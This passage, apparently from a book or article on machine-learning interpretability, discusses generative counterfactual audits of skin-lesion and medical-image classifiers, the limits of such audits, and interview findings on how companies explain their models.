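Although the classifiers relied on sound features, none did well on clinical photographs that were absent from all their training data. The Scanoma app agreed most with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. An expert who finds a model's reasons familiar therefore still needs to check how often it is right.

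The images can also help distinguish between mistakes that a test score counts equally. Scanoma mistook one harmless lesion for a melanoma partly because it was dark and had an irregular pattern of pigment. Dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Scanoma made the same mistake with another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, and a developer could try to correct its reliance on that feature.

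The audit depends on the generative model changing only what affects the classifier, so DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding another way, by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm, the other academic classifier, and more malignant to Scanoma, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The dermatologists had mentioned pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in up to 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed most, falling by 0.17. The counts can therefore show the direction of an effect without showing its strength. The team could not reliably edit most other features separately, so the findings about hair and brown spots are less certain.

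Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, told Stanford HAI that one classifier had incorrectly associated hair with melanoma, and that an audit would give developers a chance to correct it. The findings on darker surrounding skin may be more serious. They were most prominent for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. If skin tone is the cause, patients with darker skin may get more false alarms. The generated images could not distinguish the effect of skin tone from that of lighting, but photographs of the same patients under different lights could help.

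### When experts don't know what to look for

Dermatologists already know which features of a mole should matter. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used generated images to study classifiers for photographs of the eye and its surroundings, images of the retina, and chest X-rays. Some of these classifiers predicted a person's demographic group or a disease elsewhere in the body, and even a specialist may not know which features of such images to look for.

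According to the summary in *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, the team trained a classifier and an image generator, then used software to identify the visual features most closely linked to the prediction and display them separately. The software did more to separate the features than in DeGrave and colleagues' study, where dermatologists had to work out which differences a pair of images contained. The experts here mainly had to explain what each feature might mean.

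Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, explain that the experts came from different disciplines, which matters because a feature may have a social cause as well as a medical one. For example, if people with a disease wore less eye make-up in their photographs, an eye doctor might look for a change in the eyelid, while someone who studies access to health care might ask which clinics took the pictures. The method doesn't identify causes, so it can't show which explanation is right. The panel's interpretation is a hypothesis that would need a separate study to test it.

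Newer tools produce counterfactual images for other specialists. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a tool for microscope slides of cancer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* for retinal images reports a test of realism. Experts could not tell generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they recognised generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Realism matters because a network may react to a flaw in an unnatural image, but a realistic image does not show that the network used the features the expert noticed. Showing that still requires a test like the colour shift.

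### Faults that audits miss

Published audits are a poor guide to how often audits find faults, because researchers who search a model and find nothing have less to report. Researchers also need access to the model, and the developers of several other skin classifiers declined to share theirs with DeGrave and colleagues. Those classifiers may have had more or fewer faults than the ones audited.

If two experts work independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of what they missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

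total ≈ first expert's findings × second expert's findings ÷ findings in common

Suppose one dermatologist describes 20 features, the other describes 15, and 12 of the features appear in both descriptions. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Together they found 23, so they probably missed about two.

The estimate assumes that every feature is equally easy to notice and that the two experts' findings are independent. Two dermatologists have similar training and may overlook the same things, in which case the estimate is too low. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have hidden patterns peculiar to AI. For instance, a classifier might use a faint trace left by a particular camera, which neither dermatologist could see or describe.

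### Explanations inside companies

Most models never receive an outside audit, so much depends on the practices of the organisations that build them. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, including banks, health care firms and manufacturers. They recruited through acquaintances and recommendations and looked for people with experience of explaining models, so the interviews probably overrepresent companies that take explanation seriously. Seventeen of the 22 were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the study's findings about doctors and bank staff who use the models therefore come mostly from the people who build them.

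Explanation often begins before a model is built. Several interviewees in finance asked business analysts which facts about a customer should matter. In heavily regulated industries, some also worked with auditors on a document that justified each input to the model. A doctor consulted in this way might have caught the asthma problem before anyone trained a network.

Builders test a model on cases where they know what it should do, look at which features matter most, and compare it with earlier versions. One consultant found that the top features were usually obvious and learned more from the fifth or sixth.

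Many interviewees had tried using LIME and SHAP to explain individual predictions, and were generally uneasy about the tools. A data scientist in finance found LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random numbers it used. SHAP gave the same result each time, but the interviewee still regarded it as only an estimate. That caution seems right, since a method can give the same misleading explanation every time. But people may be less careful in practice than in an interview. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misused such tools and trusted the results too much.

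Sometimes the fault is outside the model. One data scientist asked a colleague to check a model's settings before installing it, and the colleague said to reuse the old ones. When a problem appeared, it was hard to tell whether the model or the software around it was responsible. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network can't show that another program is sending it the wrong data.

Builders also struggle to explain their models to people outside their group, partly because they forget what others don't know. A doctor at one health care organisation described meetings about every three weeks at which people criticised the models and the builders revised them. Hong and colleagues emphasise that explanations build trust between co-workers as well as in a model. Meetings like these give co-workers a reason for that trust if the criticism leads to changes, but a persuasive presentation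 could produce the same trust without improving anything.

People who use the models often want information they can act on. According to one data scientist in health care, doctors want to know what they could change about a patient. The asthma pattern shows that they can't safely learn this from an explanation of the model.

In banks, sales staff were often more curious than customers about why the bank had refused a loan, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals. An accurate explanation could help them correct a mistake in an application, but also coach customers to game the model.
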